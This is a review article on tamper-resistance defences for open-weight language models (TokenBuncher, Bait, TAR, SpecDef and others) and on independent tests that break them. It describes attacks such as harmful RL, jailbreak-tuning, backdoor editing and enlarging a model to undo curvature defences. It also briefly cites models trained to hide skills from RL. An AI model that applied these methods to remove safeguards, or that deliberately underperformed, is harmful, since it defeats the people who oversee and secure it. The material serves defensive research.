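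The team first tried to minimise entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score after harmful RL only from 45.0% to 40.5%. The model had low entropy on the defender's prompts, but some of its answers to the attacker's prompts still varied enough to earn a positive reward.

TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning to reduce entropy, with the reward

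$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar H(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful}\\[2pt] -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar H(y \mid x)$ is the average entropy per token while the model writes answer $y$. The second line keeps the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original. During this training the model tries many different answers, including unusual ones, and Feng and colleagues credit this exploration for the better results on new prompts. The main experiments used 10,000 harmful prompts, 800 harmless ones and 200 training steps.

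### Adding noise to the unlikely tokens

A model can be nearly certain of its refusals and still rank harmful continuations above nonsense among the tokens it hardly ever picks. If an attack weakens the refusal, those harmful continuations are next in line. TokenBuncher's second component, the Token Noiser, disrupts this ranking with a loss on harmful prompts:

$$-\sum_t\Big[(1-\lambda)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t)+\lambda\sum_{v\ne y^*_t}\tilde z_v\log\pi_\theta(v)\Big]$$

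In this formula, $y^*_t$ is the token that continues the refusal at position $t$, and the $\tilde z_v$ are random positive numbers that sum to 1. Each probability also depends on the text so far. With the default $\lambda=0.01$, the loss sets a target probability of 99% for the refusal token and divides the remaining 1% at random among all other tokens. The random numbers change at every step, so on average the 1% is split evenly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each of the other tokens would get an average target probability of about one in 10 million, whether or not it leads towards harm.

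When an attack then moves probability away from the refusal, much of that probability should go to nonsense. The noise also raises entropy, which conflicts with TokenBuncher's other objective of reducing it. Training starts with a period of entropy reduction, then alternates between the two objectives at every step.

Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with and without the noise. They used ordinary harmful RL and a variant meant to undo the defence by also rewarding high entropy.

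| Defence | Attack | Harmful score | WMDP-evil | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only | Ordinary | 1.3% | 46.7% | 89.0% |
| Low entropy and noise | Ordinary | 0.8% | 8.0% | 68.8% |
| Low entropy only | Rewards entropy too | 44.8% | 39.2% | 87.8% |
| Low entropy and noise | Rewards entropy too | 0.2% | 6.6% | 58.4% |

Low entropy alone failed completely as a defence against an attacker who rewarded varied answers, because that reward gives the attacker something to optimise even when every answer is a refusal. With the noise added, the same attack damaged the model without making it harmful.

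Even under the ordinary attack, the model without noise answered 46.7% of the WMDP-evil questions correctly, although it refused almost all HarmBench requests. Adding noise also fixed this weakness. Without it, the low entropy may not have extended to multiple-choice questions, which look quite different from the requests used to build the defence.

The full method also held in several other tests:

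- Harmful RL still failed after someone had fine-tuned the defended model on harmless data by SFT, RL or DPO. Harmful scores stayed below 1%.
- When harmful prompts made up 10% of the data and mathematics the rest, the harmful score on HarmBench was 0.25%.
- An attempt to plant a backdoor also gave a harmful score of 0.25%.
- On Qwen2.5-14B, harmful RL raised the score to 45.5% without TokenBuncher and left it at zero with it.

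### How rare does a harmful answer have to be?

Both defences depend on the attacker's samples staying alike. A single compliant answer breaks the pattern, and an attacker can take many samples. The main TokenBuncher attacks used 32 prompts per step, four answers per prompt and 100 steps, which makes 12,800 samples. If each has an independent chance $p$ of being compliant, the probability of seeing at least one compliant answer is

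$$1-(1-p)^{12{,}800}$$

| Chance that one answer complies | At least one in 12,800 samples | At least one in 64,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 6.2% |

A model that refuses harmful requests 9,999 times out of 10,000 would probably still produce some harmful answers for the attacker to reinforce. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to detect such rare failures. With one response to each of the 400 HarmBench requests, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 4%, so a perfect score before the attack is weak evidence that the defence will hold.

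The first success also matters more than later ones. Suppose each compliant answer leads to an update that doubles the chance of another. If that chance starts at 1 in 10,000, the attacker would need about 10,000 samples on average for the first success, 5,000 for the next, then 2,500 and so on. The total stays below 20,000, so the first success would take about as many samples as all the rest together.

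The policy-gradient bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits the average update, and an update on a rare compliant answer can still be large. At a compliance rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound falls only to about one twenty-sixth of its value at a rate of 50%. Optimisers such as Adam, a variant of which Feng and colleagues used in their attacks, also rescale updates according to their recent size, so a small gradient can still lead to a sizeable step. The proof assumes that the policy is still close to the reference model, so it applies only to early training.

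Averaging entropy over tokens can hide uncertainty about whether the model will refuse. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a 100-token refusal except the first, where it has a 2% chance of starting to comply. The entropy is about 0.1 at that token but only 0.001 averaged over the answer, so the model looks almost certain to refuse even though one in 50 samples would comply.

This weakness has not appeared in tests so far on familiar kinds of prompts. Feng and colleagues extended the attack on Qwen2.5-7B to 500 steps, or 64,000 samples at the same rate, and the harmful score was 1.3%. If the model had complied once in 10,000 attempts, the attack would almost certainly have produced a compliant answer. Either compliance was much rarer than that, or isolated successes were not enough to overcome the noise. Sampling more varied answers raised the score to at most 1.8%. Larger groups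 didn't help the attacker either, but the team reduced the number of prompts to match, so this did not test more samples per step. All of these attacks also used little compute. At the rate of the shorter runs, 500 steps would take about 8 GPU hours, whereas training an assistant without safeguards takes 500 or more.

The defence was weaker when the attacker trained on unfamiliar prompts. Training on plainly worded requests from another dataset gave a harmful score of 1.8% on HarmBench, and training on requests with slang and misspellings gave 0.5%. The score reached 13.5% when the prompts placed harmful requests inside invented scenarios and role-play. This may be because the model was less certain how to answer those prompts, so its answers varied more in reward and training could reinforce some over others.

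Feng and colleagues then added a tenth of these unfamiliar prompts to the defence data and trained for another 100 steps. The same attack then gave only 0.5%. Developers who publish their weights have to make this kind of repair before release.

An attacker can also do some harmful SFT first, to avoid waiting for a compliant answer during RL. Feng and colleagues tried up to 2,000 steps of SFT followed by harmful RL. The model could become harmful again but lost general ability in the process. With SEAM's self-destructive loss added to TokenBuncher, the model lost more ability, and sooner. The team acknowledges that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding answers from a weakened model.

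### Evidence from other uses of reinforcement learning

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence about the mechanism. The researchers trained models to hide skills, then tried to recover the skills with RL. RL raised the accuracy of a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly from 25% to more than 50%. It did not improve a model trained to always pick the shortest option, because that model's predictable behaviour gave RL less varied answers to learn from.

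The predictable model resisted harmful RL even though it followed its rule only about 80% of the time, so occasional deviations don't always give RL enough to learn from. The deviations must also lead to better rewards often enough, which the sampling calculation assumes.

SFT on good examples undid the resistance in 10 steps in one experiment and in about 100 in another, where RL had failed. These models were hiding skills instead of refusing harmful requests, but the result supports the concern about SFT followed by RL.

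Developers face the same lack of signal when they use RL to make models safer. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies "advantage collapse" as one of two ways GRPO fails at safety training. *CHASE* (2026) describes safety-trained models as too confident for GRPO to improve easily, so it samples many answers, selects the good refusals and trains on them with SFT. Making a model highly certain on harmful prompts may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to correct with RL later.

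Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher appear to have been tested only by the teams that designed them. Newer defences for published weights don't necessarily address RL. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a protected component that blocks gradients from harmful examples. In principle, it could block these gradients whatever loss produced them, but the team tested it only against SFT and makes no claim about other methods.

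### Checking the customer's reward

A company that runs RL for customers has another option, because it controls which answers go to the customer's reward function. *Bait*, the paper that reported the $20 attack, also introduces an explicit defence of the same name. Before the service starts, the company trains a separate model to comply with harmful requests. During the customer's training, it slips some of that model's answers in among the policy's own and compares the average rewards:

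$$\delta=\bar R_{\text{bait}}-\bar R_{\text{policy}}$$

If $\delta$ is zero or more, the customer's reward appears to favour harm, and the company reverses the sign of every reward in the group. It then trains only on the policy's answers. For example, suppose the bait answers average 8 and the policy's answers score 0, 0, 0 and 4. The company changes the 4 to −4, so training makes that answer less likely, although the customer wanted the opposite.

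The default setup used 24 answers per prompt, up to six of them bait, and one prompt in five was harmful. The table shows the judge's average harmfulness rating, as a percentage, and accuracy on the customer's harmless task, both without and with the defence.

| Customer's task | Harmfulness | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EZPoints, a number game | 28.6% → 6.8% | 91.9% → 95.7% |
| AlfWorld, simulated household tasks | 59.4% → 14.5% | 50.1% → 49.1% |
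| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 61.1% → 22.0% | 62.0% → 61.1% |

On EZPoints, the defence kept harmfulness at its level before training. It was weaker and much less consistent on the other two tasks, where the standard deviation between runs was 12 to 14 percentage points.

Early in training, the check wrongly flagged about 75% of the harmless groups. This did little damage because the policy usually failed the task at that stage and all its answers scored zero. Reversing the sign of a zero reward leaves it unchanged, and a group with equal rewards has no effect in GRPO.

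A customer who knows about the check might try to recognise the bait and give it low rewards. When Huang and colleagues tested this, the check missed up to 31% of the harmful groups, but harmfulness did not rise. The customer's filter also gave low rewards to harmful answers from the policy, which spoiled the training signal. With only one bait answer per group, the filter made fewer of these mistakes and harmfulness reached 13.7%.

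Bait was compared only with no defence, so the results don't show whether it works better than TokenBuncher for a company that could use either. Like other explicit defences, Bait doesn't protect a model once an attacker has the weights.

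## Do the defences hold up under independent testing?

Most results so far come from the teams that designed the defences, and outside tests are usually less favourable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The best defences Casper and colleagues know of last only several hundred training steps when other researchers run the attacks.

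Part of this gap may come from comparing steps with examples, because each step usually trains on a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps cover 9,600 examples. But at least one claim made in steps has also shrunk. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and in the abstract they published the following year they claimed hundreds.

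### Rerunning the original tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic warning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Some of them had shown in 2023 how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training. The group then retested the defended models that the RepNoise and TAR teams had released, using attacks close to those each team claimed its model could withstand.

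The RepNoise team had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues first changed only that order, shuffling the examples differently in each of five runs. The original results fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

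TAR had the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely to restore the model's knowledge of biosecurity, and that a third raised its accuracy to only about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each reached more than 60%, close to the accuracy of the original Llama-3 model.

An attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds. If an attack works one time in five, five attempts give the attacker a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence against deliberate misuse therefore has to hold in the worst run, and holding in one test run is weak evidence that it will.

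Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's training code with a widely used library, which made the attacks more reliable. With that library, RepNoise gave no more protection than having no defence. Slightly different training settings also made attacks on TAR succeed more consistently.

One of TAR's results depended on how the model was tested, even without an attack. An early version of the defended model scored about 25% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, the same as guessing, which suggested that it had lost the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's normal chat format and took the answer from the model's whole reply, it scored above 45%. A later version of TAR fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

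Both defended models also regained harmful abilities after training on data with no harmful content. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Such data can't teach a model dangerous facts, so the defences had probably made the information harder to reach without removing it.

Qi and colleagues tested only two defences, and they accept that both may still make attacks harder in some cases. Their results undermine the stronger claim that the safeguards would survive fine-tuning in general.

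### Searching for the strongest attack

Qi and colleagues changed a few details by hand, whereas TamperBench automatically searches for the most damaging settings. Hossain and colleagues applied it to 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence.

They used nine kinds of tampering:

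- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless text, one that changed all the weights and one that used LoRA
- the same two methods with openly harmful data
- fine-tuning on harmful data in French
- three kinds of *jailbreak-tuning*, which trains a model on harmful examples combined with a jailbreak prompt
- one attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt during use.

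Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, for each pairing of a model with one of the eight training attacks. They did not search over settings for the ninth attack because each run took too much computation. They discarded trials that exceeded the 10% cap on lost MMLU-Pro score described earlier and kept the most harmful of the rest.

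Every model had at least one serious weakness. The worst StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model would score 0.75 if it complied with every harmful request and the grader rated each answer 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the models. Fine-tuning on harmless text did less damage.

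Small models seemed somewhat more resistant, mostly because their answers were worse. Under malicious attacks, the smallest raw Qwen3 model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%).

Only two of the five released models with defences showed any improvement. One used CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it can't give detailed answers to them. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

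The released TAR model did better, with a worst score of 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% without the defence. Since a refusal scores zero, its average score under these attacks was at most 0.62.

This result is harder to interpret because TAR had greatly reduced the model's general ability before any attack. The model started with an MMLU-Pro score of 18%, so the 10% cap allowed a loss of less than 2 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, so chance could easily move the score by that much. The cap may therefore have ruled out some attacks that succeeded.

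The team also built its own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. The defences included some described earlier, as well as RSN-Tune, which retrains neurons linked to safety; CTRL, which rewrites training data; and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score under malicious attacks.

| Defence | Result |
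|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher on the Llama models, which lost most of their general ability |

Hossain and colleagues tested some of these defences against attacks they weren't designed for. CRL was meant to stop jailbreak prompts and attacks on internal representations, and RSN-Tune addresses accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. They also used each method's default settings. They could not confirm that their version of RSN-Tune worked, although the original code gave no benefit in their tests either.

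Booster's failure under stronger attacks is more informative, because the team's version of it appears to work. In a separate check with a LoRA attack on Llama-2, it reduced the score from 0.18 to 0.03.

### Protection against careless tampering

Hossain and colleagues also tested a much weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples per step, the model would see at most about 1,000 examples, about 20 of them harmful. This setup is closer to what might happen if a company didn't check its data carefully.

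They first searched for the most damaging version of this weak attack, tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist it, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model. With tuned settings, Booster cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

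This fits the earlier distinction between preventing accidents and stopping motivated attackers. How much a defence helps depends heavily on the model, and a developer would need to tune it for each one. The test also favoured the defences, because the team had tuned them against the same weak attack.

The results are less reassuring about attackers, even those with little money. Someone who wants a harmful model can use more harmful data at almost no extra cost, which a careless customer has no reason to do. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that fails after a few hundred steps would barely raise the cost of an attack.

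A fine-tuning company could combine a defence like Booster with a data filter. The moderation model described earlier would reduce the harmful share of a dataset from 10% to less than 1%, which is below the share in the weak attack, but it would only reduce an 80% share to about 24%. The combination might therefore protect against careless customers but not malicious ones, though Hossain and colleagues did not test it.

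### Do defences carry over to other phases?

Attackers can target a model before, during or after fine-tuning, but most papers test a defence in only one of these phases. Li and colleagues ran a common set of experiments on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and some of these experiments tested defences against attacks from other phases. They conclude that defences built for one phase rarely work against attacks from another.

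In one experiment, Li and colleagues applied Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise to the model, then attacked it with BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by directly editing a few weights, without any fine-tuning. BadEdit had a noticeable effect on undefended models in only three of the six cases. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in those three.

| Model and task | No defence | Vaccine | BackdoorAlign | RepNoise |
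|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, film reviews | 20.7% | 40.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 40.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, film reviews | 10.9% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 4.9% |

Vaccine almost doubled the attack's success rate in one case, and RepNoise made no difference in another. BackdoorAlign looks the most reliable, but both Llama models were bad at the tasks. With BackdoorAlign, the smaller one classified 50% of film reviews correctly and the larger one 22% of news stories, when guessing would give 50% and 25%. A backdoor can seem to fail because the model no longer responds much to its input. Only Qwen3-4B did its task well, and the attack on it was weak even without a defence.

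Defences also gave mixed results in the phase they were designed for. When Li and colleagues trained on data that was 10% harmful, Lisa reduced the harmful score from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These reductions are similar to those in Lisa's original paper, but the models were still very harmful. With ordinary SFT, the models were only about 53% accurate on film reviews, so the training doesn't seem to have taught them the task properly.

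SaLoRA preserved refusals much better when the fine-tuning data was harmless than when some of it was harmful. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with SaLoRA and 96% without it. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the attack success rates were 88% and 94%.

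Whether repairs made after fine-tuning worked also depended on the model. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on 50 refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose from 82% to 88% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Why do the original results look better?

Defences most often fail independent testing because their designers tested a narrow range of attack settings. Designers usually try a few learning rates, datasets and training lengths, but an attacker can try many more. In the version that Qi and colleagues examined, TAR's designers tested 28 attacks on biosecurity knowledge, but 20 of them used the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence.

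Averaging the results of these attacks hid the failures. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 31%, which makes the defence look strong, even though an attacker who used either of those two would have succeeded.

A second cause is that designers often don't look for their own defence's weak point. Qi and colleagues examined how TAR worked and found that it made the first few steps of an attack extremely unstable. They suspect that these steps damaged the model so badly that further training couldn't restore its knowledge. An attack that kept training stable avoided most of the problem. Security researchers call an attack designed against a particular defence *adaptive*. A test without one may show only that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

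It is also hard to tell which defence is better because papers measure them differently. Hossain and colleagues checked which of six common measures of safety and general ability the papers on four defences used. No two papers shared a measure.

The choice of judge also affects the scores, as it did for Patcher. TamperBench's main results use GPT-4o mini to grade answers. When a smaller model trained to imitate the StrongREJECT grader was used instead, the average score of undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The released TAR model scored 0.41 with this judge, which is still better than no defence. But comparing scores from papers with different judges could make a change of judge look like an improvement in safety.

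### What would a convincing test look like?

Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, then test it with strong adaptive attacks of that kind. They compare this with the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a language model might be that it resists any supervised fine-tuning that costs less than a certain amount. Other researchers could then check the claim, and users would know which attacks it didn't cover.

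They also call for repeated runs with different random seeds, several measures of safety and a broad check for lost abilities. TamperBench adds a search over attack settings and a limit on how much ability the attacked model may lose. Neither fully settles how to measure an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues list steps, amount of text, computing power and human effort as possible measures, and a defence could rank well on one and badly on another.

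*TamperTest*, a separate testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after it. It combines these measurements into a single number, the tamper resistance integral, which could distinguish a model that loses its safeguards almost immediately from one that keeps them for most of the attack, even if both end up equally harmful.

Developers rarely publish such tests for their own models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, that its developer had reported testing against harmful fine-tuning before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), another set of tools for testing models with their safeguards removed, also found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously test for these risks.

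### What the independent tests leave out

Most of the tested models have no more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on larger ones and found no sign that size protects them. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83. Qwen3 scored 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 with 8 billion. None of these models had a defence, so the results don't show whether defences work better or worse on larger models.

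None of TamperBench's nine attacks uses reinforcement learning. TamperBench also doesn't test SEAM, Patcher or TokenBuncher, so its negative results don't directly apply to those three defences. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against other changes, such as removing some of the weights, merging models or storing the weights at lower precision.

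TamperBench isn't completely independent of the defences it tests. Two of its authors helped create CRL, and a third helped create another of the defences. This overlap probably did not make the results too favourable, since neither defence did well against malicious attacks.

TamperBench also focuses on whether models keep refusing, but defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model may last longer. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that current techniques resist at most a couple of hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning and that careful selection of training data improves resistance about tenfold. This estimate is not independent, because Casper co-wrote one of the main studies of this kind of data selection.

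According to Casper and colleagues, removing data about a whole field of science seems to make a model more durably safe, but filtering does not make behaviour such as refusing harmful requests more durable. A model that lacks the knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a textbook or scientific paper with the question.

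## Is there a reason in principle why weights cannot be locked?

Failed tests do not prove that a better defence is impossible, so Rosati and colleagues (2026) look for a more general answer. They argue that many implicit defences only slow harmful training down, and that the speed of training depends on how sharply the loss curves. A defender can greatly increase this curvature by changing the weights, but an attacker who knows this can undo the effect with moderate effort.

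They leave out attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch, as the *Immunization* paper does, and attackers who copy the model's behaviour into another one.

### Why curvature limits the speed of training

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is lowest at $w^*$:

$$\ell(w)=\frac{c}{2}(w-w^*)^2$$

Here $c$ is the *curvature*, which measures how quickly the slope changes. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step of gradient descent gives

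$$w_{t+1}-w^*=(1-\eta c)(w_t-w^*)$$

If $c=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, each step halves the distance to the minimum, and seven steps remove more than 99% of it. If $c=100$ and $\eta$ stays the same, each step multiplies the distance by −49, so the weight overshoots further every time and training diverges. Training converges only if the learning rate is below $2/c$, which is 0.02 in this case.

A smaller learning rate doesn't slow this example down, because a steeper loss also has larger gradients. With $\eta=0.01$, the weight reaches its minimum in one step. Training slows down when the model has other weights that share this learning rate. A second weight with a curvature of 1 would cover only 1% of its remaining distance per step, so it would need 459 steps instead of seven to reduce that distance to 1% of its starting value.

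A standard result extends this to models with many weights. Gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the size of the gradient down to $\varepsilon$ within $T$ steps if

$$T\ge\left(\frac{L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\theta_*$ is a point where the gradient is zero. $L$ is the *smoothness constant*, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and it is at least as large as the sharpest curvature. Doubling $L$ quadruples the number of steps in the guarantee.

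Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker. The defender could trap training in a bad local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and often easy to escape. The defender could also start the model further from harmful weights, but pre-trained models are already close to the weights for most tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked well. The remaining option is to increase $L$.

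The formula gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed, so a large $L$ doesn't prove that training must be slow. The defence also relies on the fact that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature forces the attacker below that rate, no usable learning rate is left.

### How SpecDef raises curvature without changing the outputs

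Rosati and colleagues built a method called Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) on this idea. A model with two weights shows how it works. Let the output be $y=w\,v\,x$, with $w=2$, $v=3$ and $x=1$, so $y=6$. SpecDef replaces $w$ with two weights, $a=2{,}000$ and $b=0.001$. Their product is still 2, so the output is the same as before for every $x$.

But the new model is far more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Adding 0.001 to $w$ in the original model changes the output by 0.003, while adding 0.001 to $b$ in the new model doubles the output to 12. If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is 9 along $w$ and 36 million along $b$, so the highest stable learning rate falls from about 0.2 for $w$ to less than one ten-millionth for $b$.

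A language model's weights form matrices, and each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its *singular values*. Rosati and colleagues prove that the sharpest curvature of the loss is at least as large as a product that includes the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The product's other factors depend on the rest of the network and on how well the matrices align, so the bound is weak for some layers.

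By default, SpecDef picks five layers at random and multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a number $\alpha$. It then adds a layer next to each of the five to cancel the change. This takes seconds and needs no training. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most about 1 percentage point.

### How quickly do defended models relearn?

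Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier methods on Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They trained each model on about 1,000 questions and tested it on 255 others. The table shows the average number of training steps until accuracy passed 60%, with a limit of 510. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

| Defence | Accuracy before training | Steps at lowest learning rate | At 10 times the lowest | At 30 times the lowest |
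|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Not reached | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4% | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

Several of the earlier defences seemed to work at the lowest learning rate, but at ten times that rate, all nine that the team applied to existing models failed within 23 to 70 steps on average.

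With $\alpha=10{,}000$, SpecDef made every run diverge by the first check, after 10 steps. The team counted a run as diverged, and stopped it, once the model had become twice as bad at predicting ordinary text. As with SEAM, ruining the model counts as a success for the defence. Because the runs were stopped, they don't show whether the models would have recovered with more training, as models did in some of TAR's simulated attacks.

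SpecDef needed a larger multiplier to resist training on harmful questions and answers. With $\alpha=10{,}000$, some runs at four of the five learning rates did not diverge. With $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$, every run diverged. A multiplier that is too small can speed up an attack, because it makes the gradients larger without making training unstable. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, training at the lowest learning rate passed the harmfulness threshold or diverged after about 33 steps, compared with 293 steps to pass the threshold without SpecDef.

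The method also worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with $\alpha=10{,}000$, and three optimisers designed to cope with sharp curvature did not defeat it at high multipliers.

A serious drawback of SpecDef is that it also blocks harmless training. The extra curvature comes from the model's weights regardless of the training data, so the method meets the stability condition but fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might raise the curvature only for harmful data.

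### What the limit theorem rules out

The same paper proves that attackers can get round this kind of defence. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in any of the defended model's weight matrices, and let $k$ be a whole number greater than 1. An attacker who knows how the defence works can obtain a model with the same outputs whose largest singular value is at most

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about $k$ times larger. Once the singular values are low enough, training is fast again.

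If $M$ is one million, a model twice as large reduces it to 1,000, and one six times as large reduces it to 10. If the defender squares $M$ to one trillion, the attacker needs a model 12 times as large to reduce it to 10. The defender can therefore raise $M$ enormously while the attacker's compute rises only in proportion to $k$, the factor by which the model is enlarged. For any given $k$, that compute grows linearly with the size of the original model.

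Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing the defence required a model about 4 times as large when $\alpha$ was 100,000 and 10 times as large when it was 10 million. With the 10-fold increase, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7 and used 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which a consumer graphics card can provide. The same increase would require much more computation and memory for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The theorem gives an amount of computation that is always enough for the attacker, but an attack that needs less may exist, although the team thinks this is unlikely.

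A second theorem shows why changing the details of SpecDef would not help. If the data are bounded and the network's other components have bounded slopes, as they do in standard language models, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any method that relies on doing so while preserving the model's outputs must therefore act on those matrices, where the attack applies.

In the main text, Rosati and colleagues apply their conclusion to any open-weight method that maximises training time for unsafe goals, but the appendix supports a narrower claim. When they measured the weights of RepNoise, TAR and other earlier defences, the singular values were close to those of an undefended model. These defences don't work by raising curvature. The evidence against them comes from tests, since the theory, according to the appendix, does not rule them out as a class.

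The theorem also doesn't directly address several other defences. SEAM depends on harmful and harmless gradients pointing in opposite directions, and TokenBuncher depends on the model's answers being too uniform for a reward to distinguish. Neither needs sharp curvature. The theorem doesn't cover explicit defences either, because the defender still controls the training.

The theorem matters less for accidental misuse. Someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident would not know about the defence or try to undo it, so raising curvature could still protect the model. But SpecDef would currently do this by preventing that person from training the model at all. It would suit a developer who wants nobody to fine-tune the model, but not one who wants to allow safe customisation.

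A determined attacker needs more resources and some expertise to overcome the defence. Rosati and colleagues expect this to deter people with few skills or resources, but not a state trying to develop weapons.

### Knowledge that remains in the weights

A model that nobody could train might still be dangerous, because refusal training usually leaves harmful knowledge in the weights. Defences against fine-tuning block only one way of reaching that knowledge. SpecDef, for example, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the model is as easy to jailbreak as before.

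Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks that involve no training could often get harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM. This result does not depend on curvature or on how long training takes, so it would remain a problem even if someone found a way around the limit theorem.

One response is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and others on data with text about hazardous biology removed. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with more scientific text in the last 50 billion.

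Their filter had two stages:

1. Flag every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms.
2. Send the flagged documents to a small classifier, and remove those it judges hazardous.

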